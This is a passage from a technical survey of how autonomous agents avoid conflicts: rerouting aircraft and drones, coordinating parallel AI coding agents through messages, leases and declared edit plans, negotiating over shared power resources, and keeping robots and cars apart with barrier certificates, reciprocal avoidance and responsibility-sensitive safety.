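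A vehicle with few options needs its neighbors to move, as when an aircraft's engine fails and it has to glide to the nearest runway. In Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi's *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), the gliding aircraft declares its path, and a program sends flyable course changes to the aircraft in its way. In simulations of more than 900 forced landings among recorded traffic around Washington, D.C., the program found a workable instruction for all 575 conflicts, in at most 5.7 seconds. About 6.5% of the instructions missed the 35-second timing threshold in an aviation standard. The method relies on the other aircraft to comply, which is reasonable in an emergency.

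### Can a language model keep drones apart?

Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, used a language model to keep drones separated in flight, the layer that F3548 leaves out. The model received a written description of a drone's speed, its distance to the next junction and the two nearest drones ahead, then chose whether the drone should accelerate, hold its speed or decelerate. The drones did not send each other plans or requests.

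The researchers started with Qwen-Math-7B, a small open-weight model. They simulated delivery traffic over Frisco, Texas, with 20 to 30 drones on merging and crossing routes, and used handwritten rules to label the right action in each situation. This gave them more than 38,000 examples. They trained one version of the model to imitate the labels. Another version produced several answers to each question, and training favored the answers that scored above the group's average.

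They then tested each version in three new traffic scenarios, with ten runs of each. The model controlled ten of the drones, and the handwritten rules controlled the rest.

| | Original model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on new examples | 27% | 88% | 53% |
| Near collisions per run, by scenario | 3.5, 3.4, 4.0 | 1.0, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.7, 3.0, 2.3 |
| Model's drones that finished without one | 12%, 20%, 5% | 77%, 62%, 52% | 57%, 27%, 42% |

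Imitation helped, but between a quarter and a half of the drones still had a near collision. A score of 88% on single decisions is much less reassuring when a flight requires a long series of them. The model was learning to copy a short set of handwritten if-then rules that a computer could have run directly. The study didn't report how those rules performed alone, so it gives no evidence that the model improved on them.

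The model's drones seem to have had particular trouble avoiding each other. The ten model-flown drones formed 45 pairs among themselves and at least 150 with the rule-following drones. With the imitation-trained model, a pair of model-flown drones was more than twice as likely to have a near collision as a mixed pair in every scenario. They may have shared routes more often, but the training rules also had a gap. When two drones approached a junction at equal speed, the rule program randomly assigned them opposite actions. Two separate copies of the model can't share that random choice without exchanging a message.

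Speed was another limitation. Each decision took about 0.2 seconds, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of drones the computer served. With ten drones, the delay would be two seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 20 meters per second to travel 40 meters. Giving each drone its own computer would avoid the queue but would add weight and use more power.

### What the messages assume

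A position is useful only if sender and receiver share a map, units and a clock. Cars get the time from satellite signals, and the basic safety message gives it in milliseconds within the current minute. If car B were moving at 20 meters per second and its clock were half a second wrong, A's computer would place it 10 meters from its true position. F3548 also requires metric units and one format for dates and times, because a supplier that read 85 meters as 85 feet would send its drone through someone else's block of airspace.

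The sender of an intent message must also be able to describe its plan as a region of space and time, and stay inside it. Drones that keep to separate regions can't hit each other, whatever they do within them. Wind or a fault can take a drone outside its region, so the protocol has one status for a drone that is expected to return and another for one that can't.

Under J3216, an agreement also requires each participant to have the ability and the authority to accept a plan. A drone company can give its software permission to delay a delivery by two minutes, but the agents that held a tournament to choose a programming language had no such permission from their users.

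AI agents can easily share a clock, and an agent can announce which file it will edit and for how long. It is much harder to specify everything the edit will affect, because a change to one file can break another, as in the example of the list and the dictionary.

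## Can software agents avoid conflicts by declaring their work in advance?

Shared code is the best place to study whether announcing work in advance prevents collisions between agents, because version control records every change and automated tests can check whether the combined program works.

Most developers combine changes with a program called git, which compares each of two branches with the last version they have in common. If only one branch changed a passage, git keeps the change. If both changed the same lines in different ways, git reports a *textual conflict*, which someone has to resolve.

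Two changes can also merge without a conflict and then fail together. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example from a program that stores prices in a database. Agent A speeds up lookups by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and makes the existing update function delete the copy whenever a price changes. At the same time, agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and git merges them without a conflict. Then:

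1. A customer looks up a price of 100, and the program keeps a copy.
2. B's function lowers the price in the database to 80.
3. The next customer looks up the price and still gets 100.

A's change works only if every update deletes the copy. B had never seen A's change, so it couldn't have known about this rule.

### How often do changes collide?

Coding agents often work in the same repository at the same time. Xu and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests overlapped in time with another in the same repository, although the same agent product had written both in nearly all these pairs. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found textual conflicts in about 28% of more than 107,000 agent pull requests.

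The simplest declaration is a list of the files an agent plans to edit. If two agents' lists overlap, one agent waits. But Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, found that such lists would miss many conflicts. They merged a sample of 715 pairs of agent pull requests, and 167 pairs had textual conflicts. In 79 of those (47%), the two agents had edited entirely different files.

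Two agents can conflict without editing the same file if they start from different versions. Suppose agent A starts on Monday and edits the pricing file. On Tuesday, somebody else changes the same lines in the main version. Agent B starts from the new version on Wednesday and never touches the pricing file, but its branch contains Tuesday's change, which conflicts with A's edit. Subramanian and colleagues managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 conflicting pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A useful declaration therefore has to include the version an agent started from, much as a drone company's filing has to include the version numbers of its neighbors' plans.

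Agents hardly need declarations just to find textual conflicts. Git can test whether two finished branches merge, typically in about 0.02 seconds, so Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking every pair. But this check runs after the agents have done the work, and it would find nothing wrong in the pricing example. Declarations are worth the trouble if they save wasted work or prevent failures that git can't detect.

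Nobody has a good estimate of how common those undetected failures are. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework. In 834 runs, only one pair of changes caused a failure that neither caused alone. They then built artificial tasks around 12 Django functions, in which a script changed a function while an agent was writing code that called it. The combined code failed in 97% of 108 runs. The first figure is probably too low, because the pairs came from changes that developers had already reviewed and may have made compatible. The second is high because the tasks were designed to cause these failures.

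A short, accurate message about the other change rescued 82% of the runs on the artificial tasks, so the agents could use the information when they had it. However, the message described a finished change, and the researchers generated it from the script that made the change. Agents working in parallel have to describe changes they haven't finished.

### One agent with both tasks, or two agents with one each?

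In November 2026, Mediratta and colleagues published ParallACT, a benchmark for agents that work on the same code for separate principals. It contains 155 pairs of requests, based on 11 open-source projects. The first request in each pair comes from a real programming task. The researchers, or a model working from their examples, wrote the second request to be one that another developer might plausibly make.

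In the 70 *complementary* pairs, the two changes have to fit together, as in the list and dictionary example. In the 85 *contradictory* pairs, both changes affect the same code, and simply combining two correct solutions fails. The name "contradictory" is a little misleading, because a single program can always satisfy both requests.

One contradictory pair of requests comes from Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The first developer wants stricter rules for variable names, including a ban on non-English letters, and the second wants an option to accept names containing dots, such as "foo.bar". Both agents have to change the same function, but the first agent rewrites its body while the second adds the option to the old body. A function that does both would split a name at the dots and apply the stricter rules to each part. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote such a function when one agent had both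 requests, and also when two agents took turns. Two agents working in parallel failed under every arrangement the researchers tried.

The next table gives the share of pairs in which the final program satisfied both requests. The number in parentheses is the cost in tokens, weighted by price, relative to one agent doing both tasks. The researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 85 of the 155 pairs. The open-weight columns average six combinations of model and coding tool, each tested on all 155.

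| Arrangement | Contradictory, Opus 4.8 | Complementary, Opus 4.8 | Contradictory, open-weight | Complementary, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% (1.00) | 72% (1.00) |
| One agent delegates to two others | 58% (1.58) | 77% (1.18) | 46% (0.66) | 59% (0.55) |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) | 60% (1.06) | 71% (0.96) |
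| Two agents, two turns each | 50% (1.88) | 80% (1.49) | 52% (1.95) | 70% (1.73) |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% (1.02) | 53% (1.05) |
| Parallel, told the other exists | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) | 19% (0.99) | 58% (1.04) |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) | 24% (1.30) | 66% (1.18) |
| Parallel, with messages at set points | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) | 27% (1.52) | 64% (1.30) |
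| Parallel, with messages and the other's request | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) | 48% (1.59) | 71% (1.24) |

The gap between one agent and two is mostly a failure of coordination. In another experiment, the researchers let agents run the tests for their own tasks and fix whatever failed. A single Opus 4.8 agent given both tasks then succeeded on 98% of the contradictory pairs. When two agents worked in parallel, each also got its own half right 98% of the time, but their combined program worked in only 38% of pairs.

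Knowing that another agent existed made little difference. Opus 4.8's rise from 16% to 26% is five more pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance, and the open-weight models did not improve on the contradictory pairs. In the best messaging arrangement for Opus 4.8, each agent had a separate inbox and was told to check in at set points. This reached 32% and 77%, but on the contradictory pairs it cost more than twice as much as having one agent do both tasks.

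Agents that took turns did far better than agents that worked in parallel unaware of each other, at about the same cost. The second agent can see the first agent's finished code, so it doesn't need a message. A second round of turns added a lot to the cost without a clear benefit.

Surprisingly, showing the second agent the history of the first agent's edits did not help. When Opus 4.8 agents could see who had changed what, they removed most of the previous agent's new lines in 30% of handovers, up from 15%. Their transcripts suggest that they often mistook the edits for failed attempts at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment had similarly mistaken another agent's work for sabotage. An edit record would probably be more useful if it also included the request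 behind each edit.

### Why did messages help so little?

In at least 94% of runs, both Opus 4.8 agents sent messages, usually before they started editing. Most conversations covered the code where the two tasks met. But the agents tended to check for messages only at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% before their first edit.

Agreement often failed to prevent conflicts too. In 59% of conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents agreed on something concrete, such as a name or who would edit which part, but 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a textual conflict. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function, with different variable names or a different order of lines. In other runs, each agent left the other to combine the changes, or both avoided the disputed code.

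When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's full request, the agents named one of themselves as the owner of the disputed code in 85% of the contradictory pairs, and conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one, although only about seven runs had no owner. Agents can more easily decide who should write a function when both know everything it has to do.

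*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar gap in January with older models. The agents knew they were teammates, but pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. In a small test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

In CooperBench, messages significantly reduced textual conflicts for most of the models, but the combined programs failed about as often as they did without messages. Late reading can't explain this result, because each message automatically appeared in the recipient's next prompt. The agents had agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, they agreed on exact line ranges but never discussed the values their code should use. A software check like the one that made Paliskara and colleagues' ordering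 agents read their messages would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Conflicts were less common when agents shared early, specific plans. Khatua and colleagues found textual conflicts in 29% of runs where an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 51% of other runs. Runs without conflicts also had more messages that mentioned particular files and line numbers. The early plans weren't assigned at random, so agents that planned early may have been better at coordinating anyway.

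### Claims, leases and a shared record

A program can check a formal claim before letting an agent start, whereas a message can go unread. Anthropic has used a very simple form of claim with parallel Claude agents. An agent claims a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder.

An agent that crashes might leave its claim in place forever. A *lease* avoids this by expiring unless the agent renews it. With a ten-minute lease, an agent might renew every three minutes while it works. If it crashes, another agent can take over the task within ten minutes.

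The first agent may only have been slow when its lease expired, so it could resume after 12 minutes and overwrite the work of the agent that replaced it. The usual remedy is to give each lease a number, called a *fencing token*, and have the repository reject any change that carries an old one. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) includes both leases and fencing tokens in a system for coding agents.

A lease also doesn't record which work is already finished. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) demonstrated this in June with *grite*, a system that keeps leases and task records inside a git repository. Sarkar simulated up to 32 agents choosing from a common pool of tasks under three arrangements. In the first, agents picked tasks freely. In the second, they had to obtain a lease before starting. In the third, they also checked a shared record of finished tasks.

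| 32 simulated agents | Duplicated work | Conflicting edits to task records | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

These agents were short scripts, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units of work rather than real code. The scripts always checked the record and skipped finished tasks, so the 0% was almost guaranteed. The 64% is more instructive because it shows a limit of leases. A lease stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the first agent finishes and releases the lease, another can repeat the task.

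Grite has no central server. Each agent keeps its own copy of a log that agents can add to but not change, and the software combines the copies by a fixed rule. Two copies with the same entries always give the same result, regardless of the order in which the entries arrived. If two agents each add a label to a task, the combined record keeps both labels, whereas a simpler system might overwrite one agent's file with the other's.

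In this design, an agent can miss a claim if it hasn't fetched the latest entries. The drone companies' discovery service avoids this problem by rejecting filings based on outdated plans. Sarkar's leases are also only advisory, so an agent can ignore one it has seen. Language-model agents that leave a third of their messages unread might well overlook a task record, and Sarkar has not yet tested such agents.

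### Can agents predict what they will edit?

A claim is more useful if it covers a particular part of the code, but the agent must then know which part it will need. Nikolaev tested this with language-model agents on 30 pairs of tasks from CooperBench, half of which tended to conflict. A planning model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, first declared which regions of which files each task would change. A smaller model then did the coding. Nikolaev ran each pair three times under each of four arrangements.

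| Arrangement | Both tasks succeeded | Runs done one task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no declarations | 23% | 0% |
| Any overlap in declarations means taking turns | 50% | 97% |
| Agents claim uncertain regions only when they need them | 22% | 40% |
| Always taking turns | 50% | 100% |

In the second arrangement, declarations more than doubled the success rate, but only by making nearly every pair of agents take turns. The declarations were so broad that agents had to take turns even in 42 of the 45 runs with compatible tasks. Always making agents take turns would have worked just as well without any declarations.

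The third arrangement was more selective and let most compatible tasks run in parallel. But it blocked any edit outside the regions an agent had declared, which stopped 46 of the 90 runs. In 45 of those 46 runs, the planner had correctly predicted which file the agent would edit but not the exact region.

A better procedure would let an agent ask to extend its claim. Drone companies can already file a new plan when a flight needs one, but Nikolaev's agents had no such option. The agents also received hints about location taken from the correct solutions, so declarations could be worse in unfamiliar code without such hints.

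Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, goes further and treats coordination as a scheduling problem. For each task $w$, let $\sigma(w)$ be the set of files it will change and $c(w)$ the set of things it relies on. Two tasks may run at the same time if

$$\sigma(w_i)\cap\sigma(w_j)=\varnothing.$$

If instead $\sigma(w_i)\cap c(w_j)\neq\varnothing$, the first task changes something the second relies on, so the first must merge before the second. If the declarations are accurate and the dependencies don't form a loop, no two agents edit the same file at once, and each task merges after those it relies on.

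Muku argues that the guarantee depends on two factual assumptions, that the declarations are accurate and that agents stay within them. This is its reply to the objection that the guarantee is a tautology, since agents that edit different files can't edit the same one. Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, uses handwritten file declarations, assumes they are accurate, and tests whether agents stay within them.

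None of the five agents tested on a shared file strayed outside its assigned files. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 45% of agents strayed, about one in 20 groups of five would include none that did.

In the main experiment, two agents worked on invoices. One renamed a field and changed its unit from dollars to cents. The other wrote code to add up invoices. Their changes merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field.

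| | No coordination | Vague warning | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The warning indicated only that a teammate might be editing something, while the plan gave the second agent the new field's exact name and format and a place in the merge order. Muku acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of scheduling from that of better information. The information probably accounts for much of the benefit, since a precise message alone rescued most of Xia and colleagues' runs.

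The first assumption is therefore the harder one to satisfy. Muku's hand-written declarations were accurate, but the model-generated ones in Nikolaev's experiment were either too broad to be useful or too narrow to work within. The pricing example is harder still, because to prevent that failure, agent B would have had to list the lookup function among the things its change relied on, even though its code never calls it.

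### What if the declared plans are incompatible?

Declarations can reveal a conflict before it causes damage, but one of the agents still has to give way. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of settling such a conflict on a simulated power grid. One agent's goal was to keep electricity cheap, and the other's was to save fuel and battery charge for emergencies. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At an hour when grid power was expensive, the first agent favored running the diesel generators and discharging the batteries, while the second favored keeping the generators off and charging the batteries.

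In the first method, the agents negotiated directly. In the second, a mediator agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. The third replaced the mediator with a fixed procedure that repeatedly averages the two proposals and gives more weight to an agent that has made concessions. If agent $i$ first proposed $x_{i,0}$ and now proposes $x_{i,k}$, and $c_{k-1}$ is the last average, its weight is

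$$w_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert x_{i,0}-c_{k-1}\rVert}{\lVert x_{i,k}-c_{k-1}\rVert}.$$

Suppose one agent wants a setting of 0 and another wants 8, so the first average is 4. The first agent moves to 2, which halves its distance from the average and gives it a weight of 2. The second stays at 8 and keeps a weight of 1. The new weighted average is $(2\times2+8)/3=4$, so the first agent is not penalized for compromising. An ordinary average would have risen to 5, further from the setting it wanted.

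Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method and scored each agent's results from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible outcome for that agent.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simple average of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation gave both agents a higher average score than the fixed procedure and left little or no room to help one agent without hurting the other, but its results varied more from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes outcomes more consistent and fairer, but somewhat less efficient. The gain in fairness is not very clear from the average scores, since the gap between the two agents' averages was 0.07 for both negotiation and the fixed procedure, and 0.12 for the mediator.

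The fixed procedure also always produces an answer, which is valuable when a decision can't wait. In one trial, the agents hadn't agreed after ten rounds because neither would give way on the batteries, so the procedure imposed its last average. However, this only works for things that can be averaged, such as power, where half a megawatt is a reasonable compromise between zero and one. It can't settle a choice between programming languages such as Rust and Go.

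### Does anyone have to see every request?

An *orchestrator* is a central program or agent that sees all the tasks and assigns the work. The ParallACT results strongly support using one, since a single agent given both requests did much better than two parallel agents given one each. Delegating the work kept most of this advantage for Opus 4.8 (58% and 77%), but the open-weight models lost more of it.

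Orchestrators can also run much larger groups. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes a system at the software company Cursor in which planning agents create tasks, other agents carry them out, and a judge decides after each cycle whether the project is complete. Cursor reports that hundreds of agents can make progress on one codebase for weeks this way, though it still calls coordination a hard problem. However, these agents all work toward one goal for one company, so the planners already know every agent's goal.

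Collecting the requests is much harder when thousands of people make them independently. Taking turns can also create the bottlenecks that Mediratta and colleagues worry about. If 100 agents each need 20 minutes with the same code, the last one waits 33 hours to start.

The objection is weaker if only tasks that might conflict have to wait. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by replaying the agent pull requests from 97 repositories with different start times. Running the tasks one at a time eliminated all cases in which two simultaneous tasks changed the same file, but the full set took 167% longer to finish in the median repository. Using a simple model to predict overlaps from information such as task titles eliminated 92% of these cases and added 65% to the completion time. With perfect knowledge of which files each task would change, the added time fell to 33%. More accurate declarations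 would therefore shorten the delay, but even perfect ones would not eliminate it.

One program also doesn't have to read every request to find possible conflicts. A register like the drone companies' discovery service could store which parts of the code each agent expects to change, and put two agents in touch when their parts overlap. Existing standards for messages between agents, such as A2A, would let them talk, but Muku notes that these standards don't specify what to send, to whom, or in what order.

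This would reduce the problem but not make it small. Subramanian and colleagues found that 7.4% of pairs of simultaneous pull requests shared a file. At that rate, an agent working alongside 1,000 others would share a file with about 74 of them. Many of those overlaps would be harmless, because a third of the pairs that shared files shared only things like documentation and settings. The register would still need a good way to identify the overlaps that mattered.

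Once two agents know that their tasks overlap, I think they should usually exchange their full requests and give the disputed code to one of them. Mediratta and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because one agent can't do everyone's work, but different agents could own different functions. Each owner would act as an orchestrator for one small piece of code, and only until the dispute ended.

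This works only if the principals trust another person's agent with their requests. Competitors might refuse to reveal even which part of a program they plan to change, since that could give away a new product.

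## How can robots be guaranteed not to collide without a central controller?

The best-trained drones in the Frisco simulation usually chose the right action, but many still had a near collision. Engineers can sometimes do better by giving each robot a *safety certificate*, a condition it checks before every movement, and proving that robots that always meet the condition never collide.

In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (2017), Wang, Ames and Egerstedt developed a safety barrier certificate for wheeled robots that each do their own calculations. They also worked on a simpler version, which Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues describe in *The Robotarium* (2016). This version is easier to follow because it assumes that a robot can change its speed instantly.

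### A speed limit that shrinks with the gap

Suppose that two robots are at positions $x_1$ and $x_2$ and must stay at least a distance $D$ apart. Define

$$h=\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2-D^2.$$

This number is positive when the robots are farther apart than $D$, zero when they are exactly $D$ apart, and negative when they are too close. The certificate limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h.$$

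The designer chooses the rate constant $\gamma$. When the robots are far apart, $h$ is large and can fall quickly. As they get closer, $h$ has to fall more slowly, and at $h=0$ it cannot fall at all.

If the robots always use their full allowance, $h$ shrinks by the same proportion every second, so after $t$ seconds it equals $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. If they approach each other more slowly than the limit, $h$ is larger. In both cases $h$ stays positive, so robots that start farther apart than $D$ remain so.

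Now put the robots on a line at 0 and 2, with a safe distance of 1 and a rate constant of 1. Here $h=2^2-1^2=3$. If the gap is $r$ and the robots close it at speed $c$, then $h$ falls at a rate of $2rc$, which is $4c$ in this case. The certificate requires $4c\le3$, so the robots may close the gap at no more than 0.75. They have to agree in advance how to divide this, because otherwise each might use all of it. With equal shares, each may approach at no more than 0.375, and the limit falls as they get closer:

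| Gap | $h$ | Fastest approach for each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.208 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each robot also has its own plan, such as driving to a charging station, and changes it only as much as needed to satisfy its share of the condition. If it planned velocity $\hat u$, it chooses the permitted velocity $u$ that minimizes $\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2$. A robot that planned to approach at 0.2 keeps that speed, and one that planned to approach at 1 slows to 0.375. On an open floor, the limit applies only to movement toward the other robot, so both can still move sideways. A robot with several neighbors must satisfy one such condition for each.

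Fixed shares sometimes slow robots unnecessarily. If one robot planned to approach at 0.6 and the other planned to stand still, a central computer would allow both plans because the total is below the 0.75 limit. With equal shares, the first robot has to slow to 0.375 even though the other isn't using its half. When Wang and colleagues simulated 20 robots changing places across a circle, the robots finished safely with or without central coordination, but took longer without it.

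In return, each robot's calculation stays small. A robot can ignore others beyond a certain distance, because a pair that far apart provably meets the condition whatever either robot does. With 100 robots, a central computer took 238 milliseconds per round of decisions, while a robot deciding for itself took about 8 milliseconds.

The certificate doesn't depend on a robot's task, so it can protect robots running programs written by outsiders. The Robotarium is a laboratory at Georgia Tech where outside researchers upload code to run on a shared group of small robots. By default, the certificate checks every command and changes it only when a collision is imminent, so that even malicious code can't make the robots crash. One program, from the University of Texas at Dallas, steered robots into a hexagon but treated them as points and had no collision avoidance of its own. With the certificate,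 it ran successfully on six robots. The laboratory runs the certificate's calculations on a central server, although Pickem and colleagues show that the robots could divide them among themselves.

### What braking limits add

A robot that needs a meter to stop can't wait until the last centimeter to slow down. Wang and colleagues therefore include each robot's greatest possible braking, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If two robots are closing at speed $c$ and both brake as hard as they can, the gap shrinks by another $c^2/2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$ before they stop getting closer. The certificate has to leave room for this, which leads to a new definition:

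$$h=\sqrt{2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)(r-D)}-c.$$

The first term is the highest closing speed from which the robots can still brake in time. If they are 2 meters apart, the safe distance is 1 meter and each can brake at 0.5 m/s², that speed is about 1.41 m/s. At 1.5 meters apart, it is 1 m/s. The argument works as before because the certificate limits how quickly $h$ may fall.

Splitting the condition equally makes less sense when one robot has better brakes, so Wang and colleagues divide it in proportion to braking ability. A robot that can brake at 3 m/s² does three quarters of the necessary braking when it meets one that can brake at 1 m/s². Each robot therefore has to know how hard the other can brake.

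In a crowd, there may be no acceleration that satisfies the conditions for all of a robot's neighbors at once. The robot then brakes as hard as it can until it stops. To make this safe, a stricter certificate requires the robots to leave enough room from the start for both to stop completely. The definition above would let one robot follow another very closely at the same speed, because the gap between them isn't shrinking. But if both had to stop and the one behind had weaker brakes, it could hit the one in front.

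The extra room comes with more interference in the robots' plans. In a simulated encounter between two robots, the stricter certificate overrode their plans for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary one. A looser version, which lets $h$ fall faster when a robot would otherwise have too little freedom, overrode them for only 2.9 seconds. It also keeps $h$ positive, but it can't guarantee that a permitted movement always exists.

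Wang and colleagues also tested the ordinary certificate on eight real robots in a cramped space, with plans designed to make them collide at the center. All eight reached the opposite side without a collision.

It is much easier to prove that robots won't collide if they can stop. *Decentralized Cooperative Conflict Resolution Among Multiple Autonomous Mobile Agents*, by Pallottino, Scordio and Bicchi, studies vehicles that can avoid each other only by turning, and only by a limited angle. Vehicles within an alert distance of each other share their information and calculate a plan together. The paper proves, but only for groups of up to five, that a safe turn always exists if the alert distance is large enough. If the distance is too short, a turn that avoids one vehicle can lead to a conflict with another.

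### What if each robot does half?

Robots can also share the work of avoiding each other by adjusting their velocities. Van den Berg, Guy and colleagues set out the best-known method in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011). A robot observes its neighbor's position and velocity and works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within the next few seconds. These form the *velocity obstacle*. If the current relative velocity is in this set, the robot finds the smallest change, $u$, that would move it outside.

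If both robots made the whole change, they would swerve twice as far as necessary. A moment later, each would find the way clear and turn back toward its goal, which would put them on a collision course again. They could keep swerving back and forth like two people in a hallway. In the reciprocal method, each robot makes at least half the change instead. If $v_A$ is robot A's current velocity and $n$ is the direction of $u$, its new velocity $v$ must satisfy

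$$\left(v-\left(v_A+\tfrac12u\right)\right)\cdot n\ge0.$$

Each robot chooses the velocity closest to its planned one that meets the collision-avoidance condition for every neighbor. It doesn't need to exchange any messages.

For example, two robots 10 meters apart drive straight at each other at 1 m/s, and their centers have to stay a meter apart. Their relative velocity has to change by 0.2 m/s, nearly all of it sideways. Each robot changes its own velocity by 0.1 m/s, and they pass a meter apart. (They also need the same habit about which side to pass on, since left and right are equally good.)

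The guarantee holds only if both robots follow the method. If only one makes its half of the change and both then hold their course, they pass just half a meter apart. In practice, robots recalculate many times a second, so the one following the method would probably make up some of the shortfall. But each time it corrects only half of what remains, and it may not correct enough before they meet.

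Wang and colleagues acknowledge that velocity-obstacle methods need little computing, but argue that the methods are unsuitable for fast maneuvers because they assume robots can change velocity instantly and then hold it.

The certificate depends just as much on the other robot doing its share. Suppose the robot at 2 ignores the certificate and drives toward the robot at 0 at a speed of 1. The robot at 0 keeps to its own limit, which at first still lets it move forward. When the gap has shrunk to 0.8, already below the safe distance, the limit makes it back away at only about 0.11, so the other robot hits it.

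A robot can protect itself by treating the other robot as a moving obstacle and doing all the avoiding. At a gap of 2, it would have to back away at 0.25 from the start to keep the closing speed at 0.75. Wang and colleagues include a condition for such obstacles, but it assumes they move at constant velocity. The robot must also know which neighbors won't cooperate, or treat all of them as obstacles and accept slower traffic. ACAS X makes the same cautious assumption about other aircraft.

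### How much room should a car leave?

On the road, the driver behind is usually solely responsible for keeping a safe distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) expressed this and other driving customs mathematically. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and called their model *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS).

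"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It doesn't try to guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway can't prevent one of them from hitting it. The paper seeks a proof because testing alone would take too long. It estimates that a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving to show that its cars were a thousand times safer than human drivers, and would have to start again after every change to the software.

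RSS is built on five rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Don't pull in front of another car without leaving it enough room.
3. Wait for others to yield to you, even when you have priority.
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, as long as this doesn't lead to a different one.

The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still speeding up. Let the rear car travel at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, and let $\rho$ be the rear car's response time. The minimum distance is

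$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{min}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max}}}\right\}.$$

Here $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration, $a_{\text{min}}$ is the least braking it will apply, and $a_{\text{max}}$ is the hardest braking assumed for the front car.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it accelerates at up to 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 21 meters before it reacts, by which time it is traveling at 22 m/s. It then needs 60.5 meters to stop. The front car stops in 25 meters, so the rear car has to start at least $21+60.5-25=56.5$ meters behind. At this speed that is a gap of 2.8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds (40 meters) under the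 two-second rule.

When the gap is shorter than this, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe.

Before a rear-end collision can occur, the distance between the cars must become unsafe. At that moment the gap is still just large enough for the rear car to stop, because the formula defines the safe distance that way. If the rear car responds as required, it either regains a safe distance or stops without hitting the car in front. The proof repeats this argument for each time the distance becomes unsafe.

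Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that there will be no accidents if all road users keep to the assumptions and respond properly, a result they call "utopia". They extend the claim from single-lane driving to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a computer-checked proof for the following distance between cars.

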